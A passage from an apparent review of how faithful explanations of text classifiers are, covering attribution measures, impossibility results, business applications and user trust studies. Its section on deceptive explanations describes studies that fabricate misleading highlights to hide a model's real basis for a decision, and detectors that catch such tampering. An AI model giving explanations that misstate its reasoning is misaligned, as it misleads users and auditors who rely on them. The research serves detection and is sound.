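
### Choosing a measure for a particular use

If the claim is what matters, the choice of measure should depend on how people will use the explanation. For a customer who wants to avoid the complaint label, the right test is whether deleting the named words changes the category. Among the one-word rationales, "angry" scored highest on comprehensiveness, but it never affects the category, because messages with "refund" or "broken" score at least 0.7 and all others score at most 0.3.

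An employee who reads only the highlighted words to confirm that they justify the label needs a rationale with good sufficiency, and "refund" is enough. But someone asking why a message is near the top of a queue sorted by score needs to know about "angry".

Shanklin and colleagues discuss a harder case, the notice that a United States lender must send after refusing credit. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed using Shapley values to choose the reasons given in the notice. Their procedure compares the applicant's score with that of a reference profile that would have been approved, divides the difference among factors such as credit history, and names the factors with the largest shares.

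The first decision is which reference profile to use. Under the regulation's official interpretation, one acceptable method is to compare the applicant with those at or slightly above the passing score. The notice should also help people see where they fell short. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that both points favour a profile close to the approval threshold. The bank's procedure allows this, but its published example uses a much stronger applicant.

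The second choice is how to treat factors that act together. In their example, a short credit history and high use of existing credit raise the log-odds of default by 4, but only when both are present. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 equally, 2 each, so a notice with room for two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. But correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either listed factor. If the lender had recorded the applicant's credit use incorrectly, the applicant would have no reason to check it based on the notice.

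Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone isn't a general solution, because when each of two factors is enough for a penalty, as with "refund" and "broken", changing only one has no effect. Shanklin and colleagues leave this choice unresolved. Their framework requires a lender to state its assumptions, and in this case the law and the purpose of the notice support one but don't settle the other.

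### When nobody can verify an explanation

Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, avoid altered texts by comparing real ones. They define two properties:

- Consistency is the probability that another text with the same explanation gets the same category.
- Sufficiency is the probability that another text to which the explanation applies gets the same category, even if that text has a different explanation.

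This sufficiency differs from the earlier measure because it concerns the categories of whole texts rather than the score of a fragment. Averaging over all texts gives a figure for the whole explanation method.

An explanation method can score well on consistency and badly on sufficiency. The selector described earlier, which picks a full stop for complaints and a comma for other messages, has perfect consistency because every message explained by a full stop is a complaint. Its sufficiency is poor because nearly every message contains a full stop. Dasgupta and colleagues show that consistency equals the accuracy of someone who guesses the category from the explanation alone, so an explanation that merely encodes the answer scores well. They also prove that SHAP is perfectly consistent, but this is because its values add up to the score minus a constant. An arbitrary division of the same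 total would be just as consistent.

Both properties depend on which texts people send. Suppose the original kettle classifier labels a message a complaint and the explanation is "contains kettle". In an ordinary month, 30% of the messages that mention a kettle might also contain "refund" or "broken", so the explanation has a sufficiency of 0.3. In the month of the defective kettles, it might be 0.9, even though the classifier ignores "kettle" in both months. Using real texts avoids broken sentences, but it can't distinguish a word the classifier uses from one that usually appears with it.

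Estimating either property requires explanations that occur more than once. Dasgupta and colleagues look at how often texts that share an explanation also share a category, and count 0 for any explanation that occurs only once. They tested this with a linear classifier of film reviews:

| Words highlighted | Estimated consistency | Estimated sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| The word with the largest weight in the classifier | 0.69 | 0.71 |
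| Words chosen by Anchors, a method that looks for sufficient conditions | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| The first word | 0.37 | 0.48 |
| All the words | 0 | 0 |

The true values in the last row are 1, but every text had a different explanation, so there was nothing to compare. A low estimate can therefore mean either that a method is unfaithful or that its explanations rarely repeat.

More data doesn't always help to tell two explanation methods apart. Dasgupta and colleagues proved that two methods can, with probability 1, give identical explanations on every finite sample, so that no calculation from the sample could distinguish them, even though the first has a consistency and sufficiency of 1 and the second has 0.5 for both. The proof assumes infinitely many possible inputs and a tester who sees only random samples of them, so a tester who can write new messages and run the classifier on them is in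 a better position.

Verification is possible when the number of different explanations is limited. Dasgupta and colleagues give a sample size that is always enough and grows in proportion to that number. For 1,000 explanations and a typical error of 0.1, it is about 6.8 million texts, though far fewer may be enough in practice. In one experiment with a decision tree with 2,048 possible explanations, 4,300 records brought the estimate to 0.9, when the true value was 1. Coarser explanations also help. On a data set about people's incomes, replacing SHAP values with less precise versions raised the estimated consistency from 0.02 to as much as 0.95. But the result then applies to the coarser explanation, so users should see that one.

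### What attributions cannot reveal

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on what anyone can infer from certain attributions, even when they are computed exactly. The theorem covers methods that are linear and have the completeness property described earlier, including SHAP and integrated gradients. Linearity means that if a model adds up a separate function of each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function.

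Suppose a user wants to infer from an attribution whether slightly increasing a feature would raise or lower the score. Let p be the user's lowest chance of being right across all models where the score rises, and q the lowest chance across all models where it falls. The theorem shows that, whatever rule the user follows,

p + q ≤ 1.

A coin toss already achieves 1. The same limit applies to deciding whether the model responds to a feature at all.

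An example with one feature shows why. Suppose a classifier uses only a message's length, and scores an empty message 0.1 and our 50-word message 0.9. With the empty message as the baseline, every complete method gives length an attribution of 0.8. The attribution would be the same whether the score was rising, falling or flat at around 50 words. In the general proof, Bilodeau and colleagues similarly keep the model's behaviour near the input fixed and change it further away until the attribution reaches any value they choose.

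The theorem makes two assumptions. First, the feature can take a range of values around its current one, and at least part of the baseline lies outside the range of interest. Second, the family of possible models is flexible enough to combine any local behaviour with simple behaviour elsewhere, as neural networks of reasonable size usually are. A word that is either present or absent doesn't meet the first assumption, so the theorem doesn't directly cover attributions based on deleting words. The same problem still occurs with those attributions. For example, the two kettle classifiers have identical Shapley values.

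The theorem also concerns the worst case, which trained models might rarely reach. To check, Bilodeau and colleagues trained networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, but none of text. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on images.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove a separate limit on global feature rankings. When two features are strongly correlated, no ranking can match every trained model, stay the same after retraining with a different random seed, and place one of the two above the other.

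Attributions are still reliable for linear models, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that gradients correctly detect whether a model responds to a sufficiently small change. A user can also run the model on the changes that matter instead of using attributions. If there is a limit on how quickly the output can change, enough runs will detect a feature's influence with as much certainty as the user wants. But the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that may change together. In one of Bilodeau and colleagues' examples, checking whether a model responds to ten pixels takes about 20,000 runs.

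For text, answering a specific question can take much less computation. One run of the classifier shows whether deleting "refund" changes the category, and testing every combination of ten words takes 1,024 runs. An attribution is still useful for deciding which ten words to test.

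## Explained text classifiers in business and information systems research

Information systems researchers study how "individuals, groups, organizations, and markets interact with IT", according to a definition cited by Brasse, Broder and colleagues (2023) in *Explainable artificial intelligence in information systems*. Much of this work is design science, in which researchers build something to solve a practical problem and then evaluate it. Vaishnavi, Kuechler and Duraisamy (2025), in *Design Science Research in Information Systems*, call the result an artefact, which can be an object or a process. An explained text classifier contains two artefacts, the classifier and the method that explains it, and accurate classifications are no evidence that the explanations are faithful.

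### Keeping advertisements off adult web pages

Companies that advertise online don't want their brands to appear next to pornography or hate speech. Martens and Provost tested SEDC, their search for minimal sets of words, on data from a firm that helps advertisers avoid such pages. The data set had 25,706 web pages, half of them with adult content, and a vocabulary of 73,730 words. It recorded how often each word occurred on each page, giving rarer words more weight. Martens and Provost trained support vector machines on 90% of the pages. On the rest, a linear version classified 96.2% correctly and a nonlinear version 93.3%.

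The linear classifier's 73,730 weights explain it completely and faithfully, but the list is too long for anyone to read. Martens and Provost first tried to replace it with a shorter explanation that would still cover every page. They trained a decision tree on the classifier's decisions so that it would imitate the classifier. The tree had 327 nodes and matched the classifier on only 87% of pages. Its decisions differed from the classifier's more often than the classifier's differed from the human labels, so a developer who used the tree to investigate an error might be studying a mistake that only the tree had made. Pruning made the tree smaller but reduced the match further.

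Listing the words with the largest weights didn't work either. The list would need more than 700 words to include "porn" and more than 10,000 to include "xxx". Even the top 2,000 words contained a full explanation for fewer than half of the pages, because pages use such different vocabulary. The explanations of 100 pages used 810 different words, some of them Spanish.

Explanations of single pages were much shorter:

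| Classifier | Pages explained within 30 words | Average words in smallest explanation | Average seconds to first explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 84% | 15.1 | 3 |
| Nonlinear | 82% | 11.1 | 169 |

Systems like the firm's take a few hundredths of a second to decide whether to place an advertisement, and they make billions of these decisions a day, so neither version of the method could explain every one. Martens and Provost intended the method for the few decisions that a customer or developer asks about.

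They also compared the pages that the linear classifier correctly labelled as adult with those it mislabelled as adult. SEDC explained 90.3% of the mistaken labels within 30 words, using 9.2 words on average, but only 76.0% of the correct ones, using 15.3 words on average. The higher rate for mistakes is useful because people are more likely to ask about them. The 84% figure seems a little high, because fewer than 5% of the pages that this classifier labelled as adult were mistakes, so the average over all of them should be close to 76%. If the 84% comes from a sample of 100 pages, as some of the other results do, chance could explain the difference.

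Martens and Provost assumed faithfulness rather than testing it, which is mostly safe for classifiers that ignore word order.

### How explanations exposed wrong labels

Some of the classifier's apparent mistakes involved doubtful labels. The labels came from several sources, including paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. One page labeled "non-adult" had a 35-word explanation that included "porn", "hardcore", "explicit" and "nudity". Martens and Provost concluded that the classifier was probably right and the label wrong.

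The explanation is a good reason to look at the page again, but it isn't enough to overturn the label. SEDC picks out the words that count most towards the category, so it leaves out any that count against it. The kettle classifier labels "no refund needed, lovely kettle" a complaint, and the explanation is "refund". Someone who saw only that word might conclude that the human label, "not a complaint", was wrong.

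Other explanations showed that the classifier really had made a mistake, because they contained only words unrelated to adult content. For one page, the words were "welcome", "searches", "jpg", "investments", "index", "fund" and "domain", and for another they were "searches" and "airline".

To find out why the classifier relied on such words, Martens and Provost looked for the most similar page labeled "adult". For the investment page, the closest match shared 44 of its 57 words, including "fund", "investments" and "trading". That match might have been mislabeled, or it might have contained adult images, which a text classifier can't process, so the developers knew to check it. Martens and Provost call this a hyper-explanation, an explanation of why the ordinary explanation is odd or missing.

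An explanation can be missing because the page contains no words that the classifier uses, or because it contains so much adult vocabulary that deleting 30 words isn't enough. SEDC can also explain why a page was wrongly labelled "non-adult", by finding words whose removal would change the label to "adult". It found such words for all 46 of these errors. For one page, they were "watch" and "bikini". The training data presumably included many swimwear shops and few pages that mixed bikinis with nudity, so the developers could look for more pages of the second kind.

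These examples show that the explanations could help developers find faults. Martens and Provost acknowledge that they didn't rigorously study how much insight people gained from the explanations.

### The seven-gap framework

Martens and Provost also wanted to describe what explanations do for an organisation. They started from a framework by Kayande and colleagues (2009), which covers the gaps between the user's idea of how things work, the system's model and reality. Kayande and colleagues assumed that the system was usually better than the user, so they concentrated on explanations that bring the user's thinking closer to the system's.

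Martens and Provost made two changes. They let explanations work in the other direction, so that a user who spots a fault can get the system improved. They also replaced the single user with three roles, each with a gap to reality and a gap to the system:

| Role | Learning about reality | Learning about the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | what kinds of pages might carry the company's advertisements | why the system blocked a particular page |
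| Manager | what objectionable content exists, which helps to sell the service | whether the system is fit for use, and how to answer customers |
| Developer | what kinds of training data to collect | what caused an error and how to fix it |

The seventh gap, between the classifier and reality, narrows when developers correct faults. Martens and Provost note that it can also widen when a user who asks for a change is mistaken about reality.

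The framework is useful here because people want an explanation to describe both the classifier and reality, and it separates the two. A faithful explanation describes the classifier, and it describes reality only as far as the classifier does. In the month of the defective kettles, the faithful explanation of a complaint label was "kettle". A developer would know from this exactly what to fix, but a manager might take it as information about kettles in general.

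An unfaithful explanation can make a gap look closed when it is still open. If the explanation names "refund" and "broken" when the classifier responds only to "kettle", a manager will think that the classifier works as expected and approve it. Martens and Provost expect acceptance of the system to rise as the gaps close, but it would also rise in this case, so greater acceptance isn't evidence that the explanations are faithful.

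### Linguistic rules for BERT

The decision tree failed as a summary of the advertising classifier, but some organisations still need an explanation of the whole model. Binder, Heinrich and colleagues (2022) argue in *Global reconstruction of language models with linguistic rules* that a company that analyses new customer reviews every day can't check a separate explanation for each one. They looked for a set of rules that would reproduce BERT's decisions.

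Their version of BERT classifies individual words in a review, not the whole review. In one task, it marks aspect terms, which name something the customer has an opinion about, such as "screen". In the other, it marks sentiment terms, which express the opinion, such as "good". The data were 150,000 sentences from Yelp restaurant reviews and 150,000 from Amazon laptop reviews.

A rule can refer to specific words or to broader linguistic properties. These include a word's part of speech, its meaning according to a dictionary database, and its grammatical relation to another word. One of the rules is

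If word i is a proper noun, word k is an adjective, and i is the subject of k, then k is a sentiment term.

In "Overall, the BurgerBarn is amazing", the rule picks out "amazing". It works for any other name and adjective in the same relation, whereas rules about specific words would require a separate rule for each pair. On the restaurant reviews, the rule reproduced about 350 of BERT's sentiment terms, and 89% of the words it picked out were also among BERT's.

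Binder and colleagues generated the rules automatically. They used 65% of the sentences to find rules that applied at least ten times, then used another 15% to build up a rule set, adding a rule only if it improved the match with BERT. If two rules disagreed about a word, the more precise one decided. They measured fidelity on the remaining 20% as

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

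Precision is the share of words marked by the rules that BERT also marked, and recall is the share of words marked by BERT that the rules also marked. Both measure agreement with BERT, whether or not BERT's labels are correct. F1 is more informative here than the percentage of words on which the rules and BERT agree. BERT marked only about 10% of the words in the restaurant reviews as aspect terms, so an empty set of rules would agree with it on about 90% of words.

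The table gives the fidelity of each rule set, with the number of rules in brackets:

| Kind of rule | Aspects, restaurants | Aspects, laptops | Sentiment, restaurants | Sentiment, laptops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One specific word | 75.0% (1,169) | 78.0% (944) | 76.8% (757) | 75.0% (700) |
| One linguistic property | 58.4% (27) | 53.4% (35) | 65.9% (15) | 57.8% (21) |
| Up to two words, specific words allowed | 78.2% (9,770) | 82.4% (9,004) | 81.7% (5,627) | 79.1% (5,491) |
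| Up to two words, linguistic properties only | 66.0% (2,791) | 62.8% (2,718) | 69.9% (1,787) | 65.7% (1,973) |

Binder and colleagues conclude that a rule set can have high fidelity or be easy to understand, but not both. They suggest the last row for someone who values the two equally. They base this on a second measure of simplicity, the number of different words and properties in the rules, which is below 300 for every set in the last row and at least 700 for every set in the first.

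The last row may not be the best compromise. The sets in the first row have higher fidelity and fewer rules, and each rule is as simple as "'flavorful' is a sentiment term". A reader could check a list of 757 words in an afternoon, but would struggle with 1,787 rules about grammar. Allowing rules about pairs of words adds only 3 to 5 percentage points to the first row's fidelity and requires seven to ten times as many rules.

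### What the match with BERT shows

Unlike many applied studies, this one tests fidelity. But the test compares only outputs, so it can't show that BERT uses grammar the way the rules do or contains anything like a word list. Binder and colleagues are careful to say that they "reconstruct" BERT's decisions instead of explaining them.

A useless rule can have a high F1, as the kettle classifier shows. Of the eight texts that deleting words from "refund broken kettle" can produce, the classifier labels six as complaints. The rule "complaint if the message contains refund" finds four of those six with no false positives, so its F1 is 0.80. A rule that labels every text a complaint finds all six but also includes the other two, and its F1 is 0.86. This second rule scores higher only because complaints are so common among these texts. The problem doesn't arise in the review data, where a rule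 that marked every word as an aspect term would have an F1 of only about 0.18. But because F1 depends on how common a category is, the 82% for laptop aspects and the 82% for restaurant sentiment don't necessarily represent equally good reconstructions.

Binder and colleagues also looked for rules that would reveal discrimination, for example by gender or origin, and found none. They suggest that companies could use such rules for audits, including to show compliance with European data protection law. Relying on the rules alone would be risky, because even the most detailed rule sets miss about a fifth of the words that BERT marked, and the method discards any pattern that occurs fewer than ten times in the training data. The rules could easily miss discrimination against a small group. An auditor could test for it more directly by changing the group mentioned in a review and checking whether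 BERT's output changes.

The same kind of test would help establish whether the rules describe how BERT works. If a rule depends on a grammatical relation, a tester could rewrite the sentence to remove that relation and check whether BERT still marks the word.

### Decision support, fake reviews and depression

In *Transparency and accountability in AI decision support* (2020), Kim, Park and Suh instead built a convolutional network whose structure makes it easier to explain. A convolutional network runs a set of detectors over short runs of neighbouring words. To explain its decisions, they adapted class activation mapping, a method from image processing. In the usual form of this method, the network averages each detector's output over the whole text, multiplies each average by a weight for the category, and adds up the results. The score before conversion to a probability is therefore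 a sum of contributions from each position in the text, and a heat-map displays these contributions.

This division is exact, but each position usually covers several words. If a detector responds strongly to "refund broken", the map doesn't show whether either word alone would have been enough. Kim, Park and Suh report that their classifier performed about as well as the models they compared it with, and they describe their example explanations as "human-interpretable and relevant". Both qualities concern plausibility, and the examples don't show whether changing the highlighted words would change the decision.

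Several more recent studies deal with fake reviews. *Deconstructing Review Deception* (2024) uses counterfactual explanations for classifiers that detect fake reviews, including ones written by GPT models. It tests the counterfactuals on five data sets and emphasises that they are diverse and specific, but counterfactuals can have both qualities and still include unnecessary changes. *Towards the development of an explainable e-commerce fake review index* (2024) combines BERT with LIME on Amazon reviews and lists a "LIME confidence score" among its keywords. Such a score would be evidence of faithfulness only if it measured how well LIME's simple model matched BERT. If it is BERT's own probability, it measures only how sure the classifier is. Outside the field's main journals, *Explainable Deep Learning Model for ChatGPT-Rephrased Fake Review Detection Using DistilBERT* (2025) applies a smaller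 version of BERT to genuine-looking reviews that ChatGPT has reworded.

Faithfulness is especially important in fake review detection because people usually can't recognise a fake review themselves and have little besides the explanation to judge the label by. Most people can recognise a complaint, so they would notice if an explanation of a complaint label made no sense. But an explanation that highlighted exaggerated praise in a review labelled fake would convince them, even if the classifier had only learned to detect a phrase that one language model often uses.

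*From prediction to explanation* (2024) examines how managers should respond to negative reviews that are likely to influence other customers. It notes that a deep-learning model may flag such a review without giving the manager a reason. The two kinds of learning in the seven-gap framework are easy to confuse here. The manager wants to know what makes a review influential, while a faithful explanation shows what the classifier used to predict influence. If long reviews attract more attention, the classifier may use length, and the explanation may correctly show this. That wouldn't mean that the manager should worry about length, or that answering the longest reviews first would help.

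*What Symptoms and How Long?* presents a deep-learning model that detects depression from social media posts, and argues that such a serious decision requires an interpretable model. The model's explanations describe symptoms and how long they last, which should suit a clinician better than a heat-map of words. But as with concept bottleneck models, labeling part of a network "low mood" doesn't establish that it responds to low mood rather than, for example, to posts written late at night. A tester could check this by changing the described symptoms and the time of posting separately.

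In *Depression Detection Using Digital Traces on Social Media*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2024) add medical knowledge to a classifier for the same task, which they say most earlier studies had no effective way to do. Such knowledge may improve the classifier and make its reasons sound more like a doctor's, but that would only make the reasons more plausible, not necessarily more faithful.

The field's work on explanation often deals with finance and computer security, but less often with text in those areas. Brasse and colleagues give examples such as credit-risk assessment, loan approval, Bitcoin prices and the detection of malicious mobile apps. These tasks mostly use numerical records or program files. Binder and colleagues say their rules could be applied to financial documents and social media posts, but they tested them only on restaurant and laptop reviews.

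### How the field evaluates explanations

Brasse and colleagues provide the best overview of evaluation practice. In January 2022, they searched 105 journals and 17 conferences and analysed 180 papers on explainable AI, 79 of them published in 2021. About three-quarters of the papers developed a new method or system. The review covers all kinds of data, so its figures aren't specific to text classifiers.

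It distinguishes three kinds of evaluation:

| Evaluation | What it involves | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Functionally grounded | calculations without human participants | 68 |
| Human-grounded | people doing simplified tasks | 31 |
| Application-grounded | intended users in a real setting | 9 |

Brasse and colleagues see the lack of studies with people as the main weakness. Of the papers that developed a method or system, 71% didn't evaluate it with potential users, and only 6% evaluated it with both calculations and a user study.

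There is a second weakness in the figures, which the review discusses less. The functionally grounded category includes tests of faithfulness, but also many other calculations. Brasse and colleagues include comparisons of predictive accuracy, for example, and the length of explanations in the advertising study. So at most 68 papers tested faithfulness by calculation, and the real number is probably much lower.

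Of the 47 papers that explain whole models to experts in areas such as medicine and finance, 34% only showed that the method worked and what its explanations looked like. Those are high-stakes uses, and readers can't tell from a few examples whether the explanations are faithful.

Part of the reason may be the field's view of what explanations are for. Of the 180 papers, 83% aimed to justify a system's decisions. An influential paper by Gregor and Benbasat (1999), which Martens and Provost draw on, recommends explanations that justify a conclusion over ones that trace the rules the system followed. That was reasonable advice for the systems of the time, because their developers had written the rules and knew them. With a neural network, someone can give a good justification for a decision without knowing how the network reached it.

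Organisational questions have received even less attention, with only four of the papers studying how companies use explanations in practice. One reported, from interviews, that people in industry need methods that can handle large systems and fit into existing software. An explanation that takes three minutes, as in the nonlinear advertising classifier, may be acceptable for an occasional complaint but not for a service that must explain thousands of decisions a day.

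### Newer methods and what they measure

Some newer methods from the field measure how well an explanation matches the model, though mostly on tables of numbers. *EXPLORE* (Heinrich, Krapf and Miethaner, 2024) does not use the simple surrogate models that LIME uses. Heinrich had previously worked on the rules for BERT, which are another kind of surrogate.

EXPLORE works with a common type of neural network that divides its possible inputs into regions and behaves like a linear model within each. This lets the method calculate the exact borders between categories near a given case, and then how far each feature would have to change to alter the decision. For example, one network predicted the health of a fetus from five measurements such as heart rate. EXPLORE showed that one case the network had classified as "suspect" was so close to the border with "normal" that nearby cases were split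 almost equally between the two.

Heinrich and colleagues measured fidelity by drawing random cases near the original and checking how often the explanation assigned them the same category as the network. They counted only originals near a border between categories, since a method could otherwise score well on easy cases. They also measured robustness, or how much the explanation's predictions change when the original case changes slightly. The table gives fidelity, where 1 is perfect.

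| Data | LIME | ROLEX | EXPLORE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetal health, 3 categories | 0.686 | 0.889 | 1.000 |
| Loan outcomes, 6 categories | 0.655 | 0.681 | 1.000 |
| Reoffending, 8 categories | 0.277 | 0.624 | 1.000 |

Like LIME, ROLEX (2023) fits a simple model, but it tries to place that model at the nearest decision boundary. LIME's explanations were usually more robust than ROLEX's but had lower fidelity. A method can be wrong in the same way every time, so robustness alone is weak evidence of faithfulness.

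EXPLORE's perfect scores don't depend on the data, because a proof shows that the method reproduces the network exactly, so it must agree with the network on every case. The kettle classifier can be explained in a similar way, with a table of all eight variants of the message and their categories. That table has perfect fidelity, but one for a message of ordinary length would be far too long to read. EXPLORE's data sets have only five or six features, so its results don't show that people could understand an exact reconstruction of a larger model.

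None of the three data sets contains text, and EXPLORE would be hard to apply to text. If it worked on word embeddings, the nearest border might lie at a point that matches no real word, and a customer couldn't tell from the distance what to rewrite.

In *Curvature-Informed Local Explanations (CILE)*, Talaei, Oztekin and colleagues (2025) try to make gradient-based explanations more stable by adding second derivatives, which measure how quickly a gradient changes. They report more consistent explanations than existing methods, with no loss of fidelity or accuracy, but present CILE as a general method rather than one for text.

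Second derivatives could also be useful for text because they can show how words interact. In the smooth version of the kettle classifier, the second derivative with respect to "refund" and "broken" equals the interaction between the two words, so its sign shows whether either word alone is enough or both are needed. An explanation that reduces this information to one number per word could lose the distinction again.

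## How people respond to explained text classifiers

An employee of the shop who sees "refund" and "broken" highlighted in one message can't tell whether the highlights are faithful, because they look the same whether the classifier follows the original rule or responds only to "kettle". Over many messages, people might notice that the highlights don't fit the decisions. Faithfulness might also affect what people do without their noticing. Few experiments have tested either possibility directly.

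### Explanations for hate speech moderators

Moderators on social media decide whether to delete a post or warn its author. Bunde (2021), in *AI-Assisted and Explainable Hate Speech Detection for Social Media Moderators*, built a dashboard that shows them why a deep-learning model labelled a text hateful. People rated the dashboard as more useful, easier to use and more trustworthy when it included explanations, and they were more willing to use it.

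In *Design Principles for User Interfaces in AI-Based Decision Support Systems*, Meske and Bunde (2022) developed an interface of this kind over three design cycles with 641 participants. For the classifier, they further trained ULMFiT, a pretrained language model, on about 3,200 examples. It classified 86.5% of the test examples correctly but missed 79 of the 219 hateful ones.

In the first cycle, they interviewed 11 people with experience of moderating. The design highlighted the most important words in each comment and also showed their weights in a bar chart. Interviewees found the chart superfluous and the colours intrusive, so the chart went and the highlights stayed. In the second cycle, 190 people tried an interactive version, and about three-quarters of their answers agreed that it was useful and easy to use. The third cycle had two parts. Eighty software developers assessed the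 design principles, and 66 of them said they would use them. Another 360 people rated a web version of the interface, half of them with highlighted words and half without:

| Average rating, from 1 to 5 | Without highlights | With highlights | Effect size (r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental effort | 3.56 | 2.51 | 0.57 |
| Informativeness | 3.25 | 3.89 | 0.39 |
| Own understanding of the process | 3.61 | 3.92 | 0.21 |
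| Trustworthiness | 3.39 | 3.94 | 0.36 |

All four differences are statistically significant, and the fall in effort is large. But Meske and Bunde report no test of whether the highlighted words affected the classifier's decisions. They generated the highlights with the interpretation tool that came with their software. Their comparison couldn't have revealed a problem with the tool, because the control group saw no highlights. Participants might have given the same ratings if the highlights had been taken from a list of slurs, without using the classifier.

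One participant in the second cycle called the highlights "easy to comprehend and validate". A moderator can check whether a highlighted word is hateful, but not whether the classifier used it. The rating for understanding has a similar weakness, because participants assessed their own understanding and nobody tested it, for example by asking them to predict how the classifier would label another comment.

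Meske and Bunde acknowledge that they didn't assess how the design affects performance in a real workplace. This gap matters because the classifier missed more than a third of the hateful examples, so a moderator who trusts it more might catch fewer of them.

Riekers, Risius and Cheng (2025), in *Developing Multi-Agent Systems to Address AI Explainability Issues*, use a debate instead of highlights. Specialised AI agents argue about whether a meme is hateful in a procedure modelled on a court, and users can follow how the system reached its decision. The system had an F1 score of 0.70 in initial tests. In *MAXplain*, the same researchers let users change the agents' behaviour and the evaluation rules while the system runs.

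Riekers and colleagues say the structured dialogues make the system intrinsically explainable. The debate comes before the verdict and can influence it, but the agents might reach the same verdict whatever the arguments were. Reversing one side's argument and running the final step again would test this. They plan to assess the explanations through feedback from stakeholders, which is more likely to measure whether the debate is convincing than whether it affects the verdict.

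### Faithful highlights and random ones

Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, varied how faithful the explanations were. Participants played the role of a company's social media administrator. They labelled 15 tweets as offensive or not, then labelled the same tweets again while seeing a classifier's answers. Each participant saw one of three classifiers, which classified about 97%, 76% or 3% of tweets correctly. The worst was a copy of the best, but trained on reversed labels. Each classifier came with faithful highlights, random highlights or none. Of the 327 participants, 286 gave valid data, about 32 for each of the nine combinations of classifier and highlighting.

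To check the highlights, the researchers cut each tweet down to its four highlighted words and ran the classifier again. With the faithful highlights, its prediction stayed the same for 97% to 100% of tweets, compared with 72% to 77% for random words. This tests whether the highlighted words are sufficient, but other words in the tweet might have been sufficient too. That is especially likely for the middle classifier, which the researchers had weakened by changing every weight to 1 or −1.

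The study measured trust with a questionnaire and by observing participants' behavior. The last column of the table shows how often participants changed a correct label to match the classifier's wrong one, as a share of their opportunities to do so.

| Classifier's accuracy | Highlights | Self-reported trust | Followed the classifier into an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | faithful | 2.7 | 36% |
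| 97% | random | 2.7 | 17% |
| 97% | none | 3.0 | 6% |
| 76% | faithful | 2.6 | 12% |
| 76% | random | 2.2 | 13% |
| 76% | none | 2.6 | 11% |
| 3% | faithful | 1.9 | 7% |
| 3% | random | 2.0 | 7% |
| 3% | none | 2.0 | 9% |

Accuracy affected reported trust the most, and explanations never increased trust. Faithfulness made a clear difference only for the middle classifier, where random highlights lowered trust.

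Participants said they trusted the most accurate classifier most when it gave no explanation, but they adopted its errors six times as often when it gave faithful explanations. Faithful explanations may therefore have led people to accept mistakes they had avoided on their own. The evidence is thin because the classifier made only about one mistake per participant, so the 36% rate with faithful explanations represents a dozen people at most. Papenmeier and colleagues call these results ambiguous and say the measure needs validating.

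When participants rated how well they understood a classifier and how predictable it was, they seem to have rated how far they agreed with its answers. The worst classifier's highlights passed the sufficiency test almost as often as the best classifier's (97% and 98%). Yet when shown those highlights, participants rated their understanding of the best classifier at 3.9 and of the worst at 2.5. They also rated the worst as less predictable, although it was exactly as predictable because it always gave the opposite answer to the best.

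Random words are usually unfaithful and also look senseless, so this experiment can't separate the effects of the two. Papenmeier and colleagues leave open whether people would accept an explanation that looks meaningful but is false. In a thesis on the same experiment, *Trust in automated decision making*, Papenmeier (2019) warns that designers could deliberately build such explanations to gain users' trust.

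### Deceptive explanations

In *Deceptive AI Explanations*, Schneider, Meske and Vlachos (2020) studied deliberate deception, which a company might use to hide its reliance on a forbidden criterion or to stop competitors from copying its system. They trained a convolutional network to classify IMDb reviews, with 87% accuracy, and highlighted words using Grad-CAM, a gradient-based method. Participants saw either the network's real answer with its highlights or the opposite answer with highlights that supported it. One review praises a film but calls an actor "grossly miscast", so it partly supports either answer.

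The researchers recruited 200 people on Mechanical Turk, showed each of them 25 reviews, and asked whether the classification was correct. They removed people who responded too fast or always gave the same response, which left 3,500 responses from 140 people. On a scale from 1 to 5, average agreement was 3.74 for the real classifications and 3.58 for the reversed ones. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.008) but very small.

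Schneider and colleagues conclude that deceptive explanations can fool people. Participants accepted many false labels, but the explanations may not have been the cause. No group saw reversed labels without highlights, and some participants may have barely read the reviews, since five seconds per question was enough to stay in the study. The highlights were also faithful in one sense, because they marked the words that the network treats as evidence for the displayed label. Since only the label was false, the experiment tests whether people notice a false decision rather than a false explanation of a real decision.

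The researchers created false explanations of real decisions by leaving out certain words or randomly distorting the words' scores, but they tested only whether software could detect them. A detector trained on labelled examples was right more than 90% of the time when the tampering was heavy, but rarely more than 60% of the time when it was very light. Guessing would have been right 50% of the time.

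Another detector works without labelled examples or access to the classifier. It trains 35 stand-in networks to reproduce the classifier's decisions, then checks whether the classifier's explanations are unusually different from theirs. It could raise false alarms, because two classifiers can make the same decisions by relying on different words.

Schneider and colleagues also prove that an omission can be detected when two texts get different decisions but differ only in a word that the explanations hide. Suppose the shop's explanations never give importance to product names. If the classifier calls "about my kettle" a complaint but not "about my toaster", the explanations are leaving something out. Nobody could discover this from a single explanation. Schneider and colleagues recommend laws that give auditors access to the model itself, which would make such checks much easier.

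### Using explanations to spot a bad classifier

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019), in *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, tested what people can do with explanations. They set three tasks:

- **Choosing a classifier.** Two classifiers, one of them poorly trained, put a text in the same category. People see the evidence behind each decision and choose the more reasonable classifier.
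- **Guessing the answer.** People see only the three most important pieces of evidence and guess which category the classifier chose.
- **Resolving doubt.** The classifier is unsure. People see the evidence for and against its answer, but not the text, and guess the correct category.

Convolutional networks classified Amazon reviews and abstracts of papers in computer science, mathematics and physics. Each task used 100 texts from each collection, half of them misclassified. 367 online workers judged the reviews, and 121 people who had studied relevant subjects judged the abstracts. Scores run from −1, for a confident wrong answer, to 1, for a confident right one. The table gives average scores for five of the nine methods, with reviews first and abstracts second.

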